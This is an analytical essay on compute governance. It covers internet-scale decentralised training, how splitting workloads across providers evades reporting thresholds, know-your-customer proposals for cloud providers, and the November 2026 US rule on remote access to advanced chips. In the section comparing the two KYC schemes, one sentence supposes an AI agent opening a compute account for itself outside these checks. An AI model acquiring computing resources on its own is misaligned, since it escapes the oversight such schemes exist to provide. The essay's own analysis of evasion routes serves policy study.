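A marketplace for spare accelerators matches many owners with many renters. Its operator may own none of the hardware, but it may be the only party that knows one renter has hired machines from 50 owners. An owner with eight spare chips is unlikely to investigate customers or keep records for a regulator.

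Provider records also omit hardware that a developer owns. If the developer in the example owned 30,000 of its 38,000 chips and rented the rest, its provider's records would cover about a fifth of the run. Ansari mentions infrared imaging as a way to find undeclared data centres by their heat.

### Training across distant sites

A training run can be split among four providers at once only if their sites can work together over long distances. In ordinary training, each group of chips has a copy of the model and works on a different share of the data. After every step, the groups exchange their proposed parameter changes and all apply the same update. *Agora* (2026), a report on a system for training over the internet, notes that without careful design this communication takes longer than the calculations.

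For a model with 72 billion parameters, a full set of changes at 32 bits each takes up 288 gigabytes. A typical home internet connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, so uploading the changes from each step would take nearly 11 hours.

Low-communication methods make the exchanges rarer and smaller. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet. Each participant trained its own copy for 30 steps and calculated how far every parameter had moved. It then divided the changes into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest in each block, rounded to two bits. It saved what it had left out and added most of it to the next round, so that small changes were not lost. The participants then averaged the updates and began the next round with identical models.

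Each change also needs 12 bits to give its position in the block. Each upload therefore came to about 2 gigabytes, 146 times less than the full set. Participants uploaded only once every 30 steps, so each sent about 4,400 times less data than with full updates at every step. On the home connection, each upload would take four and a half minutes.

The method makes training less efficient, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites experiments in which training on eight sites instead of one worsened the result as much as cutting the training compute by a third. If each eightfold increase in sites raises the compute needed for the same result by half, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much as a single site, and four sites about 30% more. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the extra 30% is about 25 million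 chip-hours, or $80 million at the September 2026 price.

Before 2025, such training was mostly done as a demonstration. With DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, copies of a model could train separately for up to 500 steps with little loss of quality. Early experiments used four servers. INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, was trained in 2024 on up to 112 H100s. Covenant-72B, announced in March 2026, appears to be the largest training run over the internet with published results. The table gives estimates of the total operations in this run and earlier ones, calculated by multiplying parameters by training tokens by six, the usual number of operations per parameter for each token.

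| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Share of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.06% |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.3% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.5% |

As of the end of 2025, frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4 had used about 1,000 times as much compute as the largest training runs conducted over the internet, according to Epoch AI. Covenant-72B, which was also trained over the internet, used about a twentieth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, still far less than frontier models. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in 2023.

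*You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion article in Fair Observer, describes these networks as training "frontier-scale models" and closing the gap faster than either the United States or China. That greatly overstates the scale of a run with a thousandth of the frontier's compute, though growth has been fast. Epoch AI estimated that the compute used for internet training has grown about 20 times a year since 2020, compared with 5 times for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

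The trend may already have weakened. Another year of twentyfold growth from Consilience would have produced a run of about 6 × 10^24 FLOP by late 2026, more than ten times the compute used for Covenant-72B. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported in April that the network behind Covenant-72B planned to train a trillion-parameter model. Training it on as many tokens as Covenant-72B would take up to 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which would be back on the trend but still below the EU threshold.

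Epoch AI doubts that such networks can gather enough chips to reach the frontier this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak speed, which is above the EU threshold but well below 10^26. An investment in AI hardware similar to that in Bitcoin's network would pay for a training run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, which suggests a higher ceiling. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) expect large technology companies to stay ahead because they have far more chips and can adopt any improvement that decentralised projects make.

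Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several distant data centres, from decentralised training, in which many contributors supply machines without a central coordinator. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* explains that using several sites lets a company build near power plants that each have a few hundred megawatts to spare. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), in *Pooling Europe's compute*, recommend that Europe prepare to link its data centres, since many of its clusters are too small for frontier training on their own. They count about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation in Europe, less than a tenth of their figure for the United States.

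This makes structuring harder to recognise. Seferis and Fist treat data leaving a training run as suspicious because a normal run stays inside one data centre, but traffic between sites will become weaker evidence as more companies have legitimate reasons for it. The volume may not stand out either. With the compression used for Covenant-72B, an update for a trillion-parameter model would be about 27 gigabytes, less than many customers download to install a large model. Seferis and Fist expect the regular timing of the exchanges to reveal a run, while Kryś and colleagues think a developer could probably hide the pattern.

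Seferis and Fist say their method would fail if a developer could train parts of a model almost independently and join them at the end, because there would be hardly any traffic to detect. Researchers have tried this only on a small scale. Reinforcement learning is a more immediate concern, because much of the work is generating answers, which needs little communication. For INTELLECT-2, a 2025 model, a network of more than 800 nodes generated the answers, using four times as much compute as the machines that updated the model.

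If a training run were fully decentralised, a government would also have nobody it could order to stop it. Kryś and colleagues knew of no fully decentralised training system in 2025, and Covenant-72B was not fully decentralised either. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join without approval, but the participants exchanged their updates through storage run by one company, Cloudflare. Cloudflare could therefore have interrupted the whole run, while a cloud provider that rented eight chips to a participant would have seen an ordinary small customer.

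### Lower thresholds for each provider

The simplest remedy is to divide the legal threshold by the number of providers a developer might use. If a run of 10^26 FLOP is split among four providers, at least one must supply 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP or more, so a threshold at that level would catch the run without providers sharing records. The next table shows how quickly the duty would extend to smaller customers as the threshold falls, assuming 34% utilisation and the September 2026 price for an H100.

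| Threshold at each provider | Catches a 10^26 run split among up to | Smallest order caught over 90 days | Cost of that order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 1 provider | 38,000 H100s | $270 million |
| 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 4 providers | 9,500 H100s | $67 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10 providers | 3,800 H100s | $27 million |
| 10^24 FLOP | 100 providers | 380 H100s | $2.7 million |

Seferis and Fist accept extra false alarms because they expect only a handful of companies to be involved. That is reasonable for orders of $67 million. But far more companies can spend $2.7 million on computing, including many that train no large models, and each report would take up the provider's staff time and reduce the customer's privacy. A threshold of about 10^25 operations looks like a better compromise, and it would also match the EU's.

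### Shared records and duties on resellers

If providers share records, the legal threshold can stay high, because someone can add up the parts of a split workload. Seferis and Fist suggest that providers report large workloads under customer identifiers instead of names. Each customer would need the same identifier at every provider, and companies with the same owner would have to share one, so the identifiers would be only as reliable as the checks on who owns each company.

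If providers exchanged these records directly, each would learn how much its rivals' customers were buying, which could help it poach customers or coordinate prices. A public body that received the reports and told providers only what they needed to know would avoid most of this problem, but its database would be an attractive target for spies and thieves. Heim and colleagues expect limited effects on competition because their scheme would cover only large providers and customers with very large workloads. This argument weakens if lawmakers lower the threshold far enough to include small neoclouds, which have fewer staff to handle reports.

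For the records to be complete, resellers would have to identify their own customers, count what each one used and pass the same duties on to anyone who resold the capacity again. Resellers will be reluctant to give their customer lists to the provider that supplies them, since the provider could offer those customers a better price, but they could report to the public body instead. On a marketplace, the duties would suit the operator better than the individual owners, because the operator handles the bookings. The duties might lead some small resellers to leave the market, and buyers would then depend more on the hyperscalers.

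Private hardware needs other measures. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and thresholds for the memory and computing power of clusters. These thresholds can miss a network of many small sites, so lawmakers may also need rules for linked data centres. US export law has a test for these.

### International agreement

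A scheme adopted by only one country can also drive customers away from that country's cloud providers, and its government could then see less of what AI developers are doing. Heim and colleagues consider adoption by many countries essential, because AI companies could otherwise move their work to places with less oversight. They also warn that foreign customers, including governments, may avoid US providers that report to Washington.

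For now, the supply of chips limits this movement. A developer can find 38,000 connected H100s in only a few countries but 380 in many more, so a low threshold would probably drive away more customers than a high one. Training across distant sites weakens this limit, because four clusters of 9,500 in four countries are easier to find than one of 38,000.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global register of chips, identity checks on buyers, and limits on chip production and exports. The scheme is designed to make a halt to frontier development enforceable, and one co-author belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for such a halt. The scheme would also give whoever ran it great power over which countries and companies could develop AI. Al Ramiah and colleagues do not claim that governments are ready to agree to it.

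An agreement limited to data centres would be easier to check. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One such scheme would need special hardware in those data centres, and another data centre, verified by all parties, where they could analyse sensitive records without revealing them. The agreement could be useful without including every country. If it covered the few that host most of the world's accelerators, a customer trying to avoid it would be limited to the accelerators in other countries, and even willing buyers have struggled to find large clusters.

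## Checking who the customer is

Adding up one customer's computing power across several accounts or providers requires knowing that the accounts belong to the same customer, but providers often know little about small customers. When the US Commerce Department asked about current practice in 2021, respondents described no standard set of questions for customers. Providers normally wanted an email address and a means of payment, which anyone could supply with a free email account and a stolen card.

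Most proposals for better checks borrow from banking, where know-your-customer (KYC) rules have existed for decades.

### How banks do it

Suppose an import company applies for a bank account in the United States. The bank checks the company's name, address and registration papers against official records. It then looks for the beneficial owners, the people who own or control the company directly or through other companies. Under US rules, these generally include anyone who holds at least 25% of the company or has substantial control over it.

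Next, the bank rates the risk. It may accept a local shop after routine checks, but ask a company with foreign owners and large cash payments where its money comes from. It monitors the account after opening it, because a shop that suddenly sends millions overseas no longer fits its description. If the bank suspects a crime, it reports the customer to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury.

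Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, describe how slowly US banks adopted this system. Regulators did not enforce the banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports increased sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, and so did customers' attempts to avoid being reported. Compliance is also expensive. US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022.

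Banks can see where each payment goes, but a cloud provider usually can't see what a customer does with the chips it rents. The provider is therefore less likely than a bank to notice when a customer's activity doesn't match its stated business.

### A scheme for very large customers

Egan and Heim would apply full KYC checks only to customers that use enough computing power to train a frontier model. In 2023, they suggested initially setting the threshold at the level of GPT-4 or Claude 2, and having government and industry review it regularly. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take about 16.5 million H100-hours at 34% utilisation. Only providers with enough chips to supply that much computing power would have to take part.

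A customer would trigger one warning at 50% of the threshold and another at 80%, based on the provider's billing records, which would give the provider time to complete the checks. If the customer reached the threshold without passing them, the provider would cut off access. Egan and Heim expect providers would rarely need these warnings, because an order worth tens of millions of dollars goes through sales staff, who can start the checks before anyone signs a contract.

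Egan and Heim also expect few customers to come close to the threshold, since most use either far less computing power or far more. But they note that a developer's total use can be two to four times the compute of the final training run, because it includes earlier attempts and refinements. The count would therefore be rough, and some developers would face checks for models well below the threshold.

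The provider would collect proof of the customer's incorporation and the names of its directors and board members. It would also ask for the nationality, home address and identification number of each beneficial owner, and compare the answers with government registers. The customer would describe in general terms what it wanted the computing power for, but the provider would not look at code or data. A reseller might have to say who else would use the computing power.

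Most of this information would stay with the provider. It would report only customers that match a "high-risk" profile defined by the government, and the reports would go to a new unit in the Commerce Department. Egan and Heim suggest several warning signs:

- The customer is on a US sanctions list or on the Entity List, which names organisations subject to special export restrictions.
- Its owners, board or senior managers have strong ties to a country of concern.
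- Its funding has no clear source.
- It wants much more computing power than developers typically use for the leading models.

The last sign would flag a leading developer nearly every time it trained a larger model. Such a report would help a government that wants early warning of new abilities, but it would not indicate wrongdoing. Ties to a country of concern are also a weak sign on their own, because AI companies recruit researchers from all over the world.

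The scheme depends on providers recognising a customer that splits its orders. US competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other about customers, so Egan and Heim want official guidance or legal protection for such exchanges. They also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that would let two providers find their shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists.

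### The Commerce Department's draft rule

The US government had already begun working on a broader scheme aimed at foreign hackers, who can rent American servers for an attack and move to new ones before investigators obtain the records. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added duties concerning foreign resellers and large AI training runs. Both orders rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president special powers to deal with foreign threats.

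The Commerce Department combined the two in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a draft rule published that January by its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls.

The draft covers every US company that offers infrastructure as a service (IaaS), including US resellers. It applies to free trials and to whole physical servers as well as virtual machines, with no minimum order size. A foreign subsidiary of a US provider would not count as a US provider, though one that resells its parent's capacity might count as a foreign reseller.

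Each provider would need a written programme for identifying customers. The provider would first check whether a customer and all its beneficial owners were American. If they were, the remaining duties would not apply. Otherwise, the provider would collect the customer's name, address, place of use, payment details, email address and telephone number. It would also record the network addresses from which the customer managed the account, with the date and time of each visit.

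The provider would verify this identity before opening the account, using documents or other methods of its choice, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. If the checks failed, it could refuse the account, restrict it or monitor it more closely. It would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, and certify its programme to the Commerce Department every year. Egan and Heim propose that providers collect national identification numbers, but BIS decided against requiring them because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome.

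Under the draft, a US provider could sell through a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran a similar programme for checking customers. The provider would have to give the Commerce Department a copy of the reseller's programme within ten days of a request. If the provider knew that a reseller had not corrected a failure, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the government would have no direct way to enforce these duties against foreign resellers, so the burden would fall on the US provider.

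**Large training runs.** Under the draft, a provider would have to report any transaction that it knew could let a foreign customer train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. A provider would count as knowing this if it was aware of a high probability, and it could not avoid the duty by deliberately not asking. The report would identify the customer and its owners and give the estimated number of operations, the expected dates and the type of accelerator. It would also describe how the customer protects its model's weights and list any thefts of weights in the past four years. The draft sets no compute threshold, because BIS planned to define the technical conditions later, in separate rules.

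The Commerce Secretary could impose "special measures" that forbid or restrict accounts for a particular foreign person, or for customers in a country where many people use US cloud services for cyberattacks. A measure would last up to a year unless the Secretary extended it. Providers would have at least 180 days to comply, so a measure would do little against hackers who change servers within days, but it might work against a reseller that repeatedly serves them.

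BIS could exempt a provider from the identification programme if the provider showed that it had a good system for detecting and stopping abuse. BIS would also consider whether the provider helped the police and shared threat information with other companies. The exemption would not cover the duty to report training runs, and BIS could revoke it at any time.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the maximum civil penalty is $250,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Someone who wilfully broke the rule could be fined up to $1 million and imprisoned for up to 20 years.

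### What became of the draft

In January 2025, President Trump repealed Order 14110, the order behind the training reports and the duties on foreign resellers. The repeal did not cancel Order 13984, which was separate. The White House's *Message to the Congress on Strengthening and Promoting Innovation* (2025), sent four days before Biden left office, cited Order 13984 as part of the US response to cyberattacks. That order covers "sub-lessees" of cloud services, so it may support some checks on a reseller's customers. The Commerce Department could probably still adopt the identity checks and special measures under Order 13984, but it would need new authority for the training reports.

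AGORA, an unofficial database of AI laws, lists the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. A year later, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security wrote in *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (Issues in Science and Technology) that cloud providers still had no binding obligation to verify their customers. The proposed rule was therefore not in force in spring 2026, and its formal status since then is unclear. The November 2026 export rule on remote access to advanced chips has its own customer checks.

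### One start-up, with 8 chips and then 8,000

Suppose a start-up in Brazil rents H100s from a reseller in Portugal, which buys its capacity from a US provider. The start-up begins with eight chips and later moves to 8,000. The table shows how Egan and Heim's scheme and the Commerce draft would treat 90 days of use at each scale, assuming 34% utilisation, the September 2026 price and a threshold of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for Egan and Heim's scheme.

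| | 8 chips | 8,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $57,000 | $57 million |
| Computing power used | 2 × 10^22 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Egan and Heim: identity check | None | Full check, by day 86 at the latest |
| Commerce draft: identity check | Before the account opens | Already done; the reseller keeps it up to date |
| Commerce draft: training report | Very unlikely | Depends on the threshold |

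With eight chips, the start-up would use about a thousandth of the computing power at which Egan and Heim's threshold is set, so it would face no check under their threshold. Under the Commerce draft, the reseller would have to verify the start-up and its main owners before renting it any chips. If three founders each held 30% and an investor held 10%, the reseller would check the founders, and the investor only if it had substantial control. The US provider would certify the reseller's programme each year but might never learn the start-up's name.

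With 8,000 chips, the start-up would trigger Egan and Heim's warnings on days 43 and 69. But the provider bills the reseller, so it would need to ask who was using the chips. It could ask before the job began, because customers usually have to reserve a cluster of that size. If the reseller bought from several providers, each might supply too few chips to have a reason to ask.

The Commerce draft would not require a new identity check, but it might require a training report. The reseller would send its report to the provider within 15 days, and the provider would pass it on within 30 days of the transaction. If BIS had set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the start-up could have rented all 8,000 chips for 14 months before reaching it. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, it would have reached the limit in 43 days. The draft therefore does not settle whether the government would have learned of a $57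 million training run.

The two schemes also suit different problems. Eight chips are enough to run many models, and a hacker may need only an ordinary server, so checks that start at millions of chip-hours miss both uses. They would also miss an AI agent that opened a small account for itself, although Egan and Heim want checks to ensure that whoever rents computing power is a legitimate legal entity. If the aim is to oversee frontier training, checking every small foreign customer produces a lot of paperwork about people who could never afford it. Egan and Heim suggest combining the approaches, with light checks for all IaaS customers and much more thorough ones above the threshold.

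### Privacy and cost

Asad Ramzanali proposed know-your-customer (KYC) checks for cloud providers in *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, an essay in the winter 2026 issue of *Issues in Science and Technology*. A reply in the spring issue supports him and answers the objection that such checks amount to government surveillance. It argues that officials would learn who the customers were but not see their private content, and that banks already pass on customer information without anyone calling it financial surveillance.

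This is a good answer for names and addresses, but the Commerce draft would require other records too. A log of every visit to manage an account can show where and when a company's staff work. A training report would give the government information about a product that the customer may not have announced. The draft limits who can see the records and suggests encrypting them, but a store of identity documents, payment details and login times would still attract thieves. Egan and Heim's scheme collects more sensitive details about each person, but from far fewer customers.

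The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that its draft rule would cost US companies between $270,000 and $172 million a year in total. The range is wide because BIS did not know whether 25 companies or 1,837 would have to comply. The higher estimate, about $93,000 per company, includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, though BIS accepted that most of them probably do not resell cloud services.

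However, BIS probably underestimated the cost for the largest providers. It assumed that each company would open between 100 and 1,000 new accounts a year that needed checking, and that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. A provider with a million such accounts a year would spend $39 million on these checks alone, unless it automated them.

Small providers have fewer customers to check, but they still have to write a programme, update it and pay a lawyer to review it. BIS refused to exempt them because hackers could then use them instead of larger providers. It offered some relief by letting US resellers adopt their supplier's programme. Egan and Heim's threshold would spare almost all small companies, since few can supply enough chips to train a frontier model.

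### Customers who leave and customers who hide

Some who responded to the Commerce Department in 2021 warned that foreign customers would switch to providers based outside the United States. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, support the identity checks but recommend delaying the training reports until US allies agree to similar rules.

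The distinction makes sense commercially. A company loses little by proving its identity, but it may well avoid a provider that has to report the company's next model to the US government. But agreement among allies could take years, and until then the government would know who the foreign customers were but would not be told about their training runs. Egan and Heim also want international rules, and propose a body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards for banks and publishes a list of countries that fail to meet them.

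Customers can also use a shell company, which exists mainly to conceal its owners. If five partners each hold 20% of a company, none of them reaches the 25% ownership threshold in the Commerce draft. A provider would then have to work out who has "substantial control", but the partners can name a director who follows their instructions. Egan and Heim hoped that a US register of company owners, due to start in 2024, would make this harder. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to the register.

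ITIF, a think tank, shares the aim of keeping foreign hackers off US clouds, but its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) argues that flaws in the proposed measures would make them ineffective. Several respondents in 2021 also thought skilled hackers would get around identity checks. They are probably right about small accounts, where a hacker can use a stolen identity and discard it after a week. A false identity would be harder to maintain for a large order, because it would have to survive months of contact with the provider's staff. Few customers want thousands of connected accelerators, so the government could also investigate them individually, as Egan and Heim suggest.

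Some customers have not needed a false identity. According to Issues in Science and Technology, Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used A100 and H100 chips through Amazon Web Services, although US rules barred Chinese buyers from purchasing them. The arrangement became public only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. An identity check could have revealed it earlier. But Egan and Heim pointed out in 2023 that US export controls did not then restrict the use of such chips through the cloud, so a provider that knew who the customer was would not necessarily have had to refuse.

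### Americans outside the rule

The government would learn very little about domestic AI developers from the Commerce draft. Once a provider establishes that a customer and its owners are American, the provider has no further duties under the draft, even if the customer is training the largest model in the world. The definition of a "US person" includes anyone located in the United States, so a foreign citizen renting chips while in Chicago would count as a US person. A US company with a foreign beneficial owner would still face checks.

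This gap mattered less in 2024, because Order 14110 separately required developers of the largest models to report to the government. Now that the order has been repealed, the government would know more about a Brazilian start-up than about an unknown American one with the same number of chips, because the draft focuses on foreign customers. Officials can easily find well-known developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic without KYC. The greater risk is a large but unknown customer, which could be American.

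Egan and Heim would check large customers whatever their nationality, and suggest that technology companies might also keep records of their own AI teams' computing use. Providers already have to question every customer to find out which ones are foreign, so including Americans above a high threshold would add little work. The law is a bigger obstacle, because emergency powers meant for foreign threats are poorly suited to checks on Americans. Those checks would probably require an act of Congress.

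## Export controls on rented computing power

Shenzhen University could use A100 and H100 chips through Amazon Web Services because US export law controlled who could receive a chip, but not who could use one over a network. In November 2026, BIS closed part of this gap. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it rents a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies.

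### Why renting was not an export

The US Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and technology. They can require a licence for an export from the United States, a re-export from one foreign country to another, or a transfer within a foreign country to a new user or use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign-made advanced chip that is subject to the regulations remains subject to them after being built into a foreign server.

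According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the regulations, because the provider does not ship or transmit anything controlled to the user. BIS repeated this advice in 2014.

Meanwhile, BIS tightened its controls on the chips themselves. Since 17 November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the company operates elsewhere. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this still applied, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). So a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could not buy an H100 without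 a licence, but it appeared free to rent one from a local data centre.

### Evidence that restricted companies rented

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced US chips in the early 2020s. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes much of this to data centres built to serve Chinese customers. It adds that smugglers probably took some of the chips to China. Import figures do not show which chips went to these data centres and which were smuggled, and data centres in these countries also serve other customers.

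Individual cases are harder to find because rental contracts are private. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reports that Nvidia B300 chips, among the company's most advanced, were found in a data centre used by China Telecom. It also reports that Nvidia told data-centre operators in November 2026 that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies. Nvidia would probably not have set this condition if Chinese companies were only minor customers.

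Shenzhen University used an American provider, so it needed neither a data centre in South-East Asia nor a smuggler, only an account.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In the last days of the Biden administration, on 15 January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with conditions that depended on the destination, the amount of computing power and the buyer's security. It also added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced AI models.

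Small orders would not have needed a licence. The limit for each customer would have been a total processing performance (TPP) of 26.9 million a year, which the White House described as roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs. TPP is the export-control measure of chip power.

Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. But BIS did not formally repeal it, and the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that companies were unsure which parts of earlier guidance still applied. The November 2026 rule repealed most of the framework, including its country tiers and the control on model weights. It kept the provision that extends US controls to foreign-made chips. Without that provision, BIS could do little about many of the chips in foreign data centres.

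### The November 2026 rule

The new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so companies must already comply, although BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, because a presidential order now requires the term.

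Its main provision, section 744.24, requires a licence to supply advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP of computing power to or for companies from the countries covered. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, as in the 2024 draft on identity checks.

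The rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It treats Hong Kong as part of China. BIS will decide each licence application on its merits, and the usual licence exceptions do not apply unless BIS provides otherwise.

### How much computing power the limit allows

A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits, the speed is about half as high, so the TPP is almost the same.

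Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives 757.96, so a data centre crosses the limit when it provides 758 H100s to companies the rule covers. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* gives similar figures for other hardware.

| Hardware | Approximate TPP | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
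| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 758 H100s running for a year perform

758 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 × (31.5 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

This is just below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A customer at the limit would need just over two years to match the estimated training compute of GPT-4 and more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Renting the chips would cost about $22 million a year at the September 2026 price. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the computing power of about 2,300 times as many H100s.

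The limit therefore allows enough computing power for research and smaller models, but not for training frontier models. It is less effective at restricting the use of finished models, which is also one of BIS's aims. At the earlier estimate of ten copies per chip for a model with 100 billion active parameters, 757 H100s could run more than 7,500 copies at once. Each day, they could complete about 650 tasks that use 50 million tokens apiece, the largest token budget in the AI Security Institute's cyber tests.

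The limit is less than half the AI Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders, but the two are not directly comparable because the exemption applied to chips shipped to one customer in a year. The new limit applies to computing power that covered companies can use, regardless of when the data centre bought the chips. In May 2025, BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centres of more than 10 megawatts, whereas 758 H100s draw less than one megawatt before cooling, at the power use assumed earlier.

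TPP also measures speed rather than total use. A customer that keeps 700 H100s for three years appears to stay under the limit, while one that rents 800 for an afternoon appears to exceed it, even though the second customer would perform less than a thousandth of the operations in the year-long example. A limit on speed is easy to check when the customer signs a contract, but it is a poor measure of how large a model the customer can train.

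### A data centre in Malaysia

The rule also requires a licence for chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS considers these countries more likely than others to let chips reach prohibited users, and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries. For example, a server maker in Taiwan would need a licence to fill a Malaysian company's order for 5,000 H100s for a new data centre. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals involving only preapproved parties.

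If the data centre belonged to a company with a US parent, the server maker would not need the licence for Malaysia. It would have to report the sale to BIS by the start of the next month, listing the parties, their ultimate parents, the product, the quantity and the TPP. But the limit on service to Chinese companies would still apply, because section 744.24 has no exception for American operators abroad.

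Before the sale, the server maker must ask how the data centre checks its customers. The answer must cover whether people or companies from China or the other countries own or control any customer, directly or indirectly. If the data centre refuses to answer or does not know, this is a "red flag", and BIS presumes that the server maker knew of a prohibited use unless the server maker resolves the red flag before proceeding. The server maker therefore can't rely on its own ignorance, as it could if the government had to prove what it knew.

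The questions about control go beyond where a company has its headquarters. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* reports that BIS wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule by restructuring or spinning off a business. For example, a Chinese company could move its AI team into a new firm in Singapore but still control that firm by contract.

**Changes after the sale.** Suppose the data centre rents 500 H100s to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. Their combined TPP is 7.9 million, below the limit. Six months later, the subsidiary wants another 400, which would bring the total to 14.2 million, above it. The data centre needs a licence before it can agree, even though no chips will move, because BIS treats the change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer within Malaysia. Whoever has the equipment must get the licence, including an operator that had no part in importing it.

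The data centre also rents 1,000 chips to an independent start-up in Singapore, which uses them to train a model for a Chinese company. This counts as computing power provided "for" the Chinese company. BIS explains that the rule covers customers that help to train a model for such a company or supply it with one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that data centres may have to rewrite contracts to find out from their customers who the models are for.

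It is unclear how a data centre should count chips in the third case. If the start-up runs a chatbot on 1,000 chips and one of its 10,000 customers is a small Chinese firm, counting all the chips would put the data centre over the limit. Counting only the firm's share would keep it far below the limit, but the data centre would need the start-up's records to calculate that share.

The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share resources and balance work between them over a network. The Malaysian company therefore couldn't avoid the limit by moving 400 of the Chinese subsidiary's 900 chips to a linked site in Thailand. But a customer that rented 700 H100s from each of four unconnected providers could apparently use 2,800 chips while staying below the limit at each one. If the customer connected those chips for a single training run, it would be debatable whether the data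 centres had become linked.

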